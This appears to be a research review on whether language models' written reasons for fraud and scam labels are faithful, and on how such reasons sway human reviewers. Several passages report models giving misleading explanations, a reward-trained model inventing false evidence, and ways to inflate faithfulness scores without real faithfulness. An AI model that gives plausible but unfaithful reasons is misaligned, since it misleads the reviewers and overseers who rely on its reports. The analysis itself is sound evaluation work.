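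The 18 models whose explanations they tested came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five models served as observers: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each observer received the first record, the model's answer for it and the second record. It then predicted the model's answer for the second record, with and without the explanation.

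An observer who is already right 90% of the time has less room to improve than one who is right 60% of the time. The researchers therefore divide the gain by the share of predictions that were wrong without the explanations:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 points. The observer was wrong on 30% of the pairs without them, so the normalised gain, which is the share of errors removed, is 9 ÷ 30, or 30%. From a starting accuracy of 85%, the same 9 points would remove 60% of the errors.

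The explanations of all 18 models helped. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. These are some of the results, averaged over the five observers:

| Model explained | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% |
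| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 6.3 | 17.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 10.1 | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |

Model size matters mainly among the smallest models. The normalised gain rose with each increase in size in the Qwen 3 family, but in the Gemma 3 family it doubled between 1 and 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. The commercial models showed no clear trend, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the larger Opus 4.5.

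The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at four levels of reasoning effort and found that more effort helped Claude slightly and GPT-5.2 not at all. In the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for the user were more helpful than the models' reasoning, which was over five times as long. This is encouraging for fraud teams that show their reviewers only a short reason.

Explanations with high stated confidence produced a gain of 11.9 points, compared with 4.5 points for those with low confidence. But the high-confidence answers were correct less often (57% versus 68%). Low confidence was rare, so that comparison is less certain.

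The main limitation for fraud work is that records with about ten fixed features are much simpler than job advertisements, which a fraudster can rewrite in far more than two ways. The normalised gain also shrank as the records in a pair became less alike. None of the models is among the strongest of late 2026.

### What an observer could guess without the reason

Any sensible account of why someone might label a message SCAM could help an observer predict a model's other labels, so a gain does not prove that an explanation reveals anything about that particular model. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. This control used the three strongest models in each family.

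| Family explained | Normalised gain, own explanations | Normalised gain, swapped explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations helped more than the swapped ones in every family, and the researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But the swapped explanations gave 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the gain comes from information that another capable model could have supplied. Hong and Roth found something similar with Llama 3. Its reasoning raised an observer's accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting other models' answers.

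Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign that models have privileged knowledge of their own behaviour. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Each model learned to predict itself about as well as the other model learned to predict it. The two results are compatible, because a model's explanations can contain information specific to that model even if another model can learn the same information by studying enough of its behaviour.

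Observers tend to predict that a small change to a record will change the model's answer. In pairs where the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B as an observer wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% of the time with it. The researchers count this drop as a benefit of explanations, but an uninformative reason that merely sounded certain might also lead an observer to stay with the first answer. This effect can't explain the advantage of a model's own explanations over swapped ones, unless its own also sound more certain, but it could explain part of the much larger gain that both produce. As another control, a fraud team running the test should check whether observers given reasons do better than a simple rule that always repeats the first label.

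The size of the gain depends on the observer as well as the reasons, and better observers gain less. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash started at 78% to 79% accuracy and gained about 5 points, while the three weaker observers started at 65% to 68% and gained 11 or 12. The explanations also eliminated a smaller share of the stronger observers' errors, about a quarter compared with a third for the weaker observers.

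### Helpful on average, misleading in single cases

A rise in accuracy from 70% to 79% could mean that the reasons corrected nine predictions in a hundred and made no correct ones wrong, or that they corrected 20 and made 11 wrong. In the second case, a reviewer would regularly abandon a correct prediction after reading a reason.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. That term is a little too strong, because some of the observers might have been wrong without the explanation too.

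In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, although an observer who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight.

Explanations were much less useful for these dilemmas than for the other datasets. The normalised gain was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4%, meaning its explanations made the observers' predictions considerably worse. The researchers also tested two models on questions about social stereotypes and found gains of only 2.9% and 9.4%. Explanations may also be less useful for trafficking labels, which often involve a worker's sex or nationality. However, when the researchers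 changed race, sex or age in the income records, highly misleading explanations were no more common than otherwise. Changes in education, which is clearly relevant to income, made them 1.6 times as common.

Explanations can mislead people in the same way. In the experiment with yes/no questions, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some volunteers gave up a correct prediction because of a plausible detail that was irrelevant to the new question. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

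Specific explanations may be riskier than vague ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own unexpected behaviour. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones with confident, detailed predictions that were often wrong.

They also point out that predicting a label has little use in itself when anyone can run the model on the second input. The test stands in for situations where nobody can check, so a good score is only indirect evidence that reasons would be reliable there.

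### Do the tests agree?

If every faithfulness test measured the same thing, training a model to do well on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this with a method called FaithMATE. They used three small open models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, on multiple-choice questions about science and logic. The models always wrote their reasoning before their answers.

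For each question, they sampled 40 pieces of reasoning, scored them with one measure, and trained the model towards the highest-scoring one. In half of the runs they also trained it away from the lowest-scoring one. They then scored the trained model on all six measures:

- Early answering: cut the reasoning short. The answer should become less likely.
- Filler tokens: replace the reasoning with dots. The answer should become less likely.
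- Adding a mistake: change a word to its opposite and let the model continue. The answer should become less likely.
- Paraphrasing: reword the first part without changing its meaning. The answer should stay the same.
- Unlearning: train the model to forget the content of one step. The answer should change.
- CC-SHAP: compare the input words behind the answer with those behind the reasoning.

CC-SHAP was too slow to use for training, so it served only as a check. The researchers call the unlearning measure parametric because it changes the model's parameters instead of the text.

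| Measure used in training | Measures checked | Scores that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four text edits | The other three text edits | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| One of the four text edits | Unlearning | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Unlearning | The four text edits and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 (85%) |

If the measures were unrelated and training had no general effect, about half of the scores would improve by chance. More than half improved, but the results are far from consistent, especially among the text edits, which one might expect to agree most. The last row leaves out one configuration that trained badly. Including it lowers the figure to 48 of 60, or 80%.

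The clearest conflict was between the tests that add a mistake and those that paraphrase. After training on mistakes, the paraphrasing score fell in 8 of 12 cases, including all six for the science questions. Sun and colleagues plausibly suggest that training on mistakes rewards a model for changing its answer when its reasoning changes, so it may also change its answer when someone merely rewords the reasoning. A fraud model with this problem could change its SCAM label when "urgent" in the reason is replaced with "pressing".

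The improvements were also small. On the science questions, training on unlearning itself raised that score by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on those questions rose by 6 to 8 points on average, so the training did not change faithfulness alone. Training a model on randomly ranked reasoning would help show how much of the improvement comes from training of any kind.

A claim such as "our model's reasons are now more faithful" therefore means little without the name of the measure, and a developer who trains on one measure should report results on others. Sun and colleagues don't try to establish which measure is right.

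FaithMATE includes only one test from the four families of tests for written reasons, CC-SHAP, so it does not show whether the families agree. Other evidence suggests that they agree only loosely. When Zhao and Daumé trained models on their consistency score, student models also improved, but the largest improvement came with the smallest rise in consistency. Siegel and colleagues and Matton and colleagues reached opposite conclusions about model size, but they used different tasks as well as different tests.

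### What each test needs and what it can miss

| Test | What it needs | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the label | Label probabilities with and without the reason | A persuasive reason that cites a cue the model did not use |
| Changed inputs | Edited copies of the text and repeated answers | An influence that the tester never thought to change |
| Attribution | Label probabilities for many masked copies | A false claim about the right word |
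| Simulatability | Related inputs, the model's labels for them, and an observer | A wrong reason that happens to lead to right predictions |
| Student models | Many labels and reasons, and two training runs | A misleading reason in a mostly good collection |

A team that uses a closed commercial model can therefore run the changed-input and simulatability tests, and can train student models if it collects many more outputs.

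The tests vary widely in running time. On one data-centre graphics processor, Sun and colleagues needed about 0.04 seconds per example for early answering, 4 to 5 seconds for adding a mistake or paraphrasing, 5 minutes for CC-SHAP and 20 minutes for unlearning. At those rates, 1,000 messages would take 43 seconds with early answering and two weeks with unlearning. The fastest tests damage reasoning that comes before the answer, so they can't assess a reason that the model writes after its label.

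The reason about pressure tactics in the Northgate message could be judged faithful or unfaithful depending on the test. It would probably pass a support test but fail a changed-input test. Its result on a simulatability test would depend on the related messages. If every message with a deadline also had a web address, an observer who trusted the reason would predict every label correctly. The reason would fail only if the test included messages with a deadline but no web address, or the reverse.

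## How written reasons affect human reviewers

A reviewer who reads that the Northgate message uses "pressure tactics common in scams" rarely has a faithfulness score for that reason. The reviewer has the message, the label and the reason, and usually other cases waiting.

A fraud investigator gathers evidence about a flagged transaction and decides whether it is fraudulent. Shuster, Zloof and colleagues (2025) explain in *FIA Framework* that the investigator's report may go to managers, lawyers or the police, and that the outcome is usually fed back into the detection system as a new rule or training data. A content moderator decides which rule a post breaks and what to do about it. An annotator chooses labels that other people will later treat as correct answers.

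A plausible reason can persuade any reviewer to accept a wrong label. Even when the label is right, the reason can lead an investigator to check the wrong evidence. Suppose a model correctly marks a massage job RISKY but gives unclear pay as the reason. The investigator asks the employer about wages, gets a sensible answer and labels the posting SAFE, without looking up the phone number, which also appears on an escort site. That mistaken label may then become training data.

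### One rationale or arguments on both sides

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people choose a label when the suggested one is wrong but comes with a reason. In the study, 450 people in Germany used a copy of a social media site's form for reporting illegal content. Each person saw 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to pick the provision of German criminal law that each illegal post broke, such as the one on hate speech or the one on incitement.

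A third of the participants had no help. Another third saw one suggested provision, already highlighted, with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. The researchers deliberately made the assistance wrong on one of the two illegal posts, so half of the rationales supported a false answer. For participants who saw arguments on both sides, the wrong provision had the stronger supporting arguments.

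| Assistance | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

Which version is better overall depends on how often the model is right:

overall accuracy = share right × accuracy when right + share wrong × accuracy when wrong

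If the model is right 70% of the time, people get 74.5% of cases right with a single rationale and 79.6% with arguments on both sides. If it is right 95% of the time, they get 84.6% right with a single rationale and 81.6% with arguments on both sides. The two versions lead to equal accuracy when the model is right about 86% of the time. This threshold is rough, because the single rationale's 4.7-point advantage on correct suggestions was not statistically significant.

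Wrong suggestions misled people most when they were nearly right. The odds of a correct choice were about ten times as high when the suggested provision was irrelevant as when it was a near miss, such as incitement in place of hate speech. Giving arguments on both sides multiplied the odds of a correct choice by about 11 for near misses. For irrelevant provisions, the estimates imply a factor of about 0.8, which is no benefit. The RISKY label for the Freedom Machines advertisement may be a near miss.

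The experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the written rationale, because the people who read it also saw a highlighted answer, and no group saw a highlighted answer alone. The accuracy analyses compare only the two assisted groups, so they don't show whether a single rationale is worse than no help.

Better choices of provision did not lead to better decisions in other parts of the task. When the wrong suggestion was too broad, 91.7% of people who saw arguments on both sides chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 81.5% of those who saw a single rationale, though this difference could be due to chance. People also had to explain their reports in their own words. According to the abstract, a single rationale can make these explanations worse, but in the results they did not differ reliably between any of the groups.

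### Labels that people adopt without a reason

People follow suggestions even when no reason comes with them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label excerpts from community conversations. The main set had 200 excerpts from New York discussions about COVID-19 and 20 possible themes, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people read each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

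Without help, these majorities chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. When annotators could see GPT-4's choices, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on whether the screen listed them, listed them with a note that they came from AI, or highlighted them in advance. Annotators also became more confident in most of the assisted groups, but they did not work faster.

The task has no agreed correct answers, so this experiment measured agreement and confidence rather than accuracy. Some of the extra agreement may be an improvement, since unaided annotators often disagreed with each other and a suggestion could remind someone of a theme they had overlooked. However, the experiment can't distinguish useful reminders from undue influence.

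A fraud team then risks grading the model on labels that the model has influenced. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 when compared with the majority labels of unaided annotators, but 0.79 when compared with the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. "Basing decisions on data" was also one of the rarest motives for vaccination in the unaided labels, with four cases, but appeared 19 times after annotators saw the suggestions. A team can protect itself by having reviewers label a random sample of cases before they see the model's output.

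A label alone greatly changes people's judgments, so an experiment on written reasons needs a group that sees only the label. Otherwise the label's influence will look like an effect of the reason.

### Warnings about phishing emails

*Enhancing Phishing Defenses* (Greco, Desolda and colleagues, 2025) tested email warnings with and without human-written explanations on 900 people. A later paper by some of the same researchers reports that the explanations cut the share of people who clicked through to a phishing site from 20.8% to 11.8%.

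The later paper, *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?* (Cau, Desolda and colleagues, 2025), tested whether language models could write the explanations instead of people. The 750 participants believed they were trying out a new email program. They worked through 14 emails, two of which were phishing, and a warning appeared if they clicked a phishing link. A fifth of them saw handwritten explanations, and their data came from the earlier experiment. The others saw explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 70B, which either named a suspicious feature or described what would have made the email safe.

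Among people who saw feature-based warnings on phishing emails, 7.48% clicked through when Claude wrote the warnings and 14.62% when Llama did, a difference just short of statistical significance. Cau and colleagues give Claude's figure as 8.90% elsewhere in the paper. Claude's result also did not differ significantly from that of the handwritten warnings, and they conclude that automation does not reduce protection. That conclusion is too strong, because a study with groups of 150 can miss a real difference.

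The more useful result for judging written reasons comes from a false warning. The researchers made the program flag a genuine email with a warning citing a mismatch between a link's text and its destination. One of their examples is the text "protect your account" on a link to a facebook.com page. The mismatch is real, but such mismatches are common in genuine emails, so the warning presented weak evidence as strong.

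| Generated explanations | Clicked through on phishing | Clicked through on the genuine email |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a suspicious feature | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Describing what would have been safe | 12.0% | 10.0% |

Between 86% and 90% of people obeyed the wrong warning on a genuine email, about the same share as obeyed the correct warnings, so the explanations did little to help people tell the two apart. Fewer people clicked the link in the genuine email when the warning used the second style, but the difference between the styles was not significant. The lower click rate also means that the warning put more people off a safe link, which is the opposite of the reduction in false positives reported in the abstract. Participants lost nothing by ignoring a genuine email, so people might question a wrong warning more often when it blocks something they need.

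The experiment measured people's behaviour and asked how much they trusted the warnings. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. People found Llama's warnings easier to understand than the handwritten ones, but Llama's feature-based version had the highest click rate on phishing among the generated warnings. A team that chooses a model only by asking reviewers whether its reasons are clear could easily choose the wrong one.

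None of this shows how people react to invented details, because two researchers had checked the explanations and removed hallucinations. They also rejected Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B because neither gave a reason why the genuine email was suspicious. That made sense because the experiment needed a complete set of warnings, but in a working system, a model's failure to justify a label could be a sign that the label is wrong.

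All three experiments used online recruits, and professionals may respond differently. Fraud analysts know more about fraud, but they also read far more alerts. In several of Cau and colleagues' groups, each extra point of familiarity with the warning, on a five-point scale, was associated with 1.8 to 3.2 times the odds of clicking past it. An analyst who sees similar reasons all day may stop reading them closely.

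### What fraud research has measured

*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* covers 18 sources on fraud and investigation and finds evidence from people or users in three: the phishing-warning experiment, a comparison with reviewers in *Telecom Fraud Detection Based on Large Language Models* (2026), and the set of 500 automated card-fraud investigations by Shuster and colleagues. It is doubtful that the last one counts as such evidence, because a language model did the rating.

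Their system, called FAA in an earlier version of the paper, starts from a flagged transaction. It plans a line of inquiry, writes code to search the cardholder's transactions, draws charts and interprets them, then repeats the process until it has enough evidence. It then writes a report, which a separate "detective" agent reads to decide whether the transaction is fraudulent. Half of the 500 test cases were fraudulent, and all of the data was synthetic.

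Shuster and colleagues had a language model read the full report of each investigation and rate every piece of evidence on a five-point scale for its impact on suspicion, its relevance, its novelty, and its logical consistency with the rest. The model rated 72% of the evidence as having a high or very high impact, all of it as relevant, and none of it as inconsistent.

These ratings would not detect a well-made fabrication, because an invented purchase 500 miles from the cardholder's home would still be relevant, new and consistent with a theory of fraud. The detective agent's performance is better evidence that the reports contained real information. Working only from the reports, it reached F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.99 on the two datasets, whereas GPT-4o had classified 29 of 50 transactions correctly from the transaction details alone.

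A written reason could also be wrong without anyone noticing. In one dataset, most merchant names contained the word "fraud", and the model labeled every transaction fraudulent until the researchers removed the word. Had they left it in, a report could have earned high ratings for its analysis of distances and spending even though the merchant's name determined the label.

Shuster and colleagues expect the reports to reduce analysts' workload and errors, but they describe no test with analysts.

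The survey ranks tests for fabricated or unfaithful reasons among its weakest areas of evidence. Papers tend to present generated explanations, or compare them with attribution scores, without showing that the explanations match their sources. Some experiments intervene on a model's reasoning, but the survey classifies them as research methods, not yet routine checks. The survey's count is limited because one author coded all the sources, it stops in May 2026, and banks may have run tests that they don't publish for fear of helping fraudsters.

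Two of the studies it proposes would fill much of this gap. In the first, auditors would inspect free-form reasons, reasons based on attribution scores, and explanations derived from tools. The measure of success would be how many fabricated or unsupported reasons the auditors caught. The second, a controlled study, would test whether model-written case summaries improve reviewers' accuracy and speed, and how the summaries affect disagreement and overreliance. It would measure the net benefit to reviewers after accounting for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

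The survey gives no formula for net benefit, but for accuracy it could be:

net benefit = share right × change in accuracy when right + share wrong × change in accuracy when wrong

Suppose that, compared with seeing only the label, seeing written reasons raises reviewers' accuracy by 5 percentage points when the label is right and lowers it by 15 when the label is wrong. The reasons would then raise overall accuracy by 3 points if the model is right 90% of the time, but lower it by 3 points if the model is right 60% of the time. A fraud team would also have to weigh the two kinds of error, since missing a scam and freezing an honest customer's account have different consequences.

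### Why an imperfect reason can still help

A reviewer who sees only the label RISKY can either trust it or redo the whole analysis. A written reason lets the reviewer check specific claims without redoing everything. For example, a reviewer who searched the Freedom Machines advertisement for "only accepting 120 passionate people" and didn't find the phrase would have grounds to doubt the output, which the label alone would not provide.

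Some evidence suggests that people notice weak reasons. In *APOLLO* (2024), an exploratory study of generated phishing warnings, people thought the email behind one warning was less dangerous than the others. The researchers suggest that an attempt to justify a false alarm might itself alert the user to the mistake. The wrong warning in the larger experiment had no such effect on most people. Cau and colleagues report that people who avoided phishing links often cited details from Claude's explanations, such as a mismatched address. They take this as confirmation that the content changed behaviour, but people wrote these comments after deciding, so the details may only have justified the choice. The drop from 20.8% to 11.8% is stronger evidence that reasons help when the label is right.

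Whether a reason helps reviewers catch a wrong label probably depends on how hard its claims are to check. Anyone can search a posting for a fee, but choosing between hate speech and incitement takes legal knowledge. When the suggested provision was wrong, most people who saw a single rationale also chose the wrong provision. Checking a reason's claims also won't reveal a cue that the reason leaves out.

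Greco and colleagues suggest that false alarms may call for simpler warnings or warnings without explanations, but nobody knows in advance which alarms are false. Sekwenz and colleagues propose the more practical rule of showing arguments on both sides when the model's confidence is low. Reviewers could then have a single, quicker reason when the label is very likely to be right. This works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right, and none of the 18 fraud sources in the survey reports evidence of that.

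## Ways to make written reasons more faithful

Checking a written reason can't supply a cue that the model left out, so developers have also tried to make the reasons more faithful, either by training the model or by changing the system around it.

Training a model to give faithful reasons requires examples of such reasons, which are hard to get. An expert can explain why they think a message is a scam, but the model may have based its label on something else.

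### Training on constructed reasons

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* gets its training reasons from the model's own behaviour:

1. The model labels a text.
2. The researchers replace one word with a placeholder and measure how far the probability of that label falls. They repeat this for every word.
3. They take the word with the largest fall as the reason for the label.
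4. They put the reason into one of three styles. For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the reason can be the word "hate", the sentence with "hate" blanked out, or an edited sentence meant to reverse the label, "I love waking up early".
5. They train the model to give this reason when asked for one.

The formula for step 2 is:

influence of a word = P(label | text) − P(label | text with the word replaced)

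Under the crude rule in the Northgate example, this procedure would select the web address, even though an analyst might have chosen the deadline.

The researchers trained two sizes of Tulu-2, a chat model built on Llama 2, on about 50,000 constructed reasons for each task and style. They then asked for reasons on new texts, made the edit that each reason implied, and counted the reason as faithful if the label changed. These are the results for the style that names one word:

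| Task | 7B model, before | 7B model, after | 13B model, before | 13B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of social media posts | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Relation between two sentences | 19.9% | 45.7% | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| Topic of news items | 24.8% | 19.9% | 18.5% | 28.1% |

Across all three styles, 15 of 18 scores rose. Training on correct labels alone improved scores little or not at all in most cases, so the constructed reasons probably caused the gains.

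The scores are still low, partly because the constructed reasons often fail the same test. On the sentiment task, blanking out the most influential word changed the label in only 34% of texts for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. In the other texts, no single word was decisive. This can happen when a message contains both a web address and a deadline, and either is enough for the label SCAM. The procedure might then select an unimportant word.

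How well the gains carry over depends on the style. Models trained to name one word also did better when they could name several. Scores rose from about 22% to 45% for the smaller model and from 23% to 44% for the larger. After learning to name words on the sentiment task, the larger model improved by 4 to 7 points on tasks it had not been trained on. Gains in the other two styles did not carry over reliably to new tasks, but training in one style often helped with another. For example, a model trained to name the important word also got better at editing a sentence to reverse its label.

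In its faithful reasons, the trained model named words like "hate" and "not" for sentiment and words like "Iraq" and "Google" for news topics, so it was not simply repeating a fixed list.

After training to name words, accuracy on news topics fell from 75% to 53% for the smaller model and from 82% to 60% for the larger, although the paper describes no significant loss of accuracy. If training also makes labels less stable, removing any word will change them more often, which would raise the faithfulness score. Blanking out random words in the trained model's input would show whether this happens. The sentiment results are more convincing because accuracy rose on that task.

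The main limitation for fraud work is that nearly all the evidence concerns single words. A model could learn to name the word that influenced its label and still give a reviewer a paragraph about pressure tactics that had no influence on the label.

### Training reasons to agree with attribution scores

Admoni and colleagues trained models on full written explanations. A Llama model answered a multiple-choice question and wrote five explanations of its answer. An attribution method scored how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to each explanation. The researchers compared the resulting word rankings and paired the explanation whose ranking best matched the answer's with the one whose ranking matched it worst. They trained the model on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, the method Zhao and Daumé used with their support score.

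The table gives rank correlations for Llama 3.1 (8B), with LIME as the attribution method:

| Explanation | Common-sense questions, before | After | Science questions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of five | 0.050 | 0.079 | −0.019 | 0.018 |
| Average | 0.182 | 0.206 | 0.120 | 0.149 |
| Best of five | 0.313 | 0.335 | 0.257 | 0.279 |

Accuracy changed by about a point at most. The gains carried over to two other question sets, where average correlations rose by 10% to 14%. The pairs were essential. When the researchers trained a model only to imitate the best explanations, the average on common-sense questions fell from 0.182 to 0.107.

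These improvements are small. On common-sense questions, training raised the average by 0.024, but choosing the best of five explanations from the untrained model would raise it by 0.131. A team that can calculate attribution scores might do better to generate several reasons and keep the best. For another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the worst score rose from 0.1083 to 0.1087. Admoni and colleagues cite this as evidence that the pattern holds across model families, but the change is negligible.

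Gains under one attribution method did not carry over to another, so it is also unclear what the trained models learned. When LIME and a gradient-based method were applied to the same five explanations, they ranked the same one first about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but random rankings would produce the same figures.

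They argue that the models did not exploit quirks of the attribution method, because cosine similarity also improved, by up to 93%, even though they trained the models only on rank correlation. However, both measures use the same attribution scores, so a quirk in those scores could raise both. The 93% gain is also small in absolute terms, from 0.011 to 0.021.

Training on any single measure can raise the score without making the reasons more faithful. A model can raise a support score by stating the label in its reason. It might raise an attribution score by repeating influential words from the message, whatever it claims about them. Sun and colleagues found that training on one text-edit measure does not reliably improve the others. Developers should therefore keep at least one different kind of test out of training, preferably one that changes the input and checks the label.

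Readers' plausibility ratings would not reveal the problem. Three people rated explanations from before and after the attribution training, and the average score was 2.92 out of 3 before and 2.88 after.

### Requiring exact quotations

A developer can also require every reason to quote the message and have a program reject quotations that don't match. The program is necessary because models vary widely in how accurately they quote. In *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, 93% of the excerpts from Gemini 3.1 Pro matched their sources exactly, compared with 42% of those from Mistral Small 4.

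The program can confirm that the quoted words are in the message, but not that they support the claim. Zhang and colleagues measured both exactness and support in 14 models. The best models gave exact and fully sufficient quotations for 72% to 78% of their claims. When the researchers searched the same source material for better quotations, the share of Claude-opus-5's claims with such quotations rose from 37% to 85%. So for nearly half of its claims, the source material contained full support that the model had not quoted.

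That repair also shows why a good quotation is weak evidence of faithfulness. The researchers found the new quotations after the model had written its claims, so quoting them can't have influenced those claims. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the quotations supported the claims and did not test what had led the model to make them. In the Northgate message, "within 24 hours" is an exact quotation and sensible to cite, but it didn't affect the label.

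*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) warns that a model required to quote its evidence can still choose quotations selectively, and suggests having an opposing system quote evidence against the claim. A strict quotation rule would also exclude claims that something is missing, such as "The advertisement names no employer", because there is no passage to quote. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) found that matching claims to passages automatically identified evidence better, but that the chosen passages fitted their claims less well.

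A stricter design would send only the quoted passages to a second classifier and use its label, so the rest of the message could not affect that classifier directly. But the first model could still choose quotations to fit a label it had already reached, and a quotation can leave out a word, such as "never", that changes the meaning.

### Supplying comparison cases

A model may misjudge a cue because it lacks information on how often the cue appears in genuine transactions. Tan, Ma and Zhang's *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2026) addresses this with FinFRE-RAG, a system that gives the model similar past transactions and their outcomes.

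A conventional classifier first ranks the features of the transaction data, and the system keeps the top ten. For each new transaction, the system finds past ones that match on categories such as card type, then selects the 20 whose numerical values are closest. The prompt describes these 20 transactions in words and states whether each was fraudulent. The language model returns a risk score from 1 to 5 and a brief explanation, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as fraud.

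The examples greatly improved the labels. On the most realistic of the four datasets, F1 rose from 0.03 to 0.61 for GPT-OSS-20B and from 0.04 to 0.62 for Qwen3-14B. The best conventional classifier scored higher, at 0.82.

The examples also changed how the model interpreted the same details. In one case, a customer with a Gmail address made a fraudulent credit card payment of about $12. Without examples, GPT-OSS-20B gave the payment a score of 2 and described the small amount as typical of legitimate purchases and Gmail as a reputable provider. With examples, it gave a score of 4 and listed the Gmail address, credit card and small amount among the signs of fraud.

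A reviewer can check part of the second explanation because it names five of the examples as fraudulent matches. But the system retrieves past transactions that share the new one's categories. If it matched on Gmail and credit cards, the legitimate examples would share those features too, so neither would help separate fraud from legitimate payments. The 20 nearest cases are also not a random sample, so the share of fraud among them is not the base rate.

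A model may also base its label on the proportion of fraudulent examples in the prompt, as Tan and colleagues found Gemma 3 often did. In one dataset, the test set contained only 13 frauds. The retrieved examples were all fraudulent for 11 of them and all legitimate for the other two. All six models with retrieval caught 11 of the 13 frauds (85%), the same number they would catch by following the majority of the examples. If a model follows the majority and then writes about the amount and the email address, its reason is unfaithful, however well it fits the examples.

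The design ensures that the prompt includes comparison cases whenever the search finds them, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses them for comparison. The researchers measured the accuracy of the labels, did not test whether the explanations were faithful, and warn readers not to treat the explanations as causal. A simple test would be to reverse the outcomes of the retrieved examples while keeping the new transaction the same. If the label reversed but the written reason still mentioned only the transaction's features, the reason would have omitted the main influence on the label.

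### Rewarding a reason-first classifier for correct labels

When the reason comes first, it can influence the label, so rewarding correct labels might also encourage better reasons. In *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models this way on orders from a Chinese payment company. The card-issuing banks had labelled each order as fraudulent or legitimate. Each model listed signs of risk and trust, weighed them, and then labelled the order. Training rewarded correct labels and, to a lesser extent, following the format, but the reward did not depend on whether the reasons were true.

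F1 roughly doubled, from 0.16–0.18 to 0.35–0.36. But about 70% of the orders the trained models flagged were legitimate, so most of the reasons they gave for suspecting fraud supported a wrong label.

The researchers also had a larger language model check the reasons for factual errors. They call the absence of such errors factual faithfulness, which earlier sections call being grounded. More than 80% of the reasons from the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters passed, both before and after training. For the model with 14 billion parameters, the pass rate fell by 46.7 percentage points after training. In one case that failed, the order data showed that an email address had first appeared 1,960 days earlier. The model called this highly unusual and took it to mean that nobody had used the address before. A long history is normally reassuring, and the researchers list it as such in another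 prompt.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the largest model invented convincing evidence to maximise its reward. However, the reward came from fixed rules about the verdict and the format, so persuasiveness itself could not raise the reward. A simpler explanation is that training did not penalise false statements, so they persisted whenever the verdict was right. The claim that larger models become less truthful is also based on only one model of each size.

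The reason-first format also did not ensure that the reasoning came before the decision. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model tended to state its verdict at the start of its reason and then justify it. This output still met the format's requirement because the reason came before the final "True" or "False".

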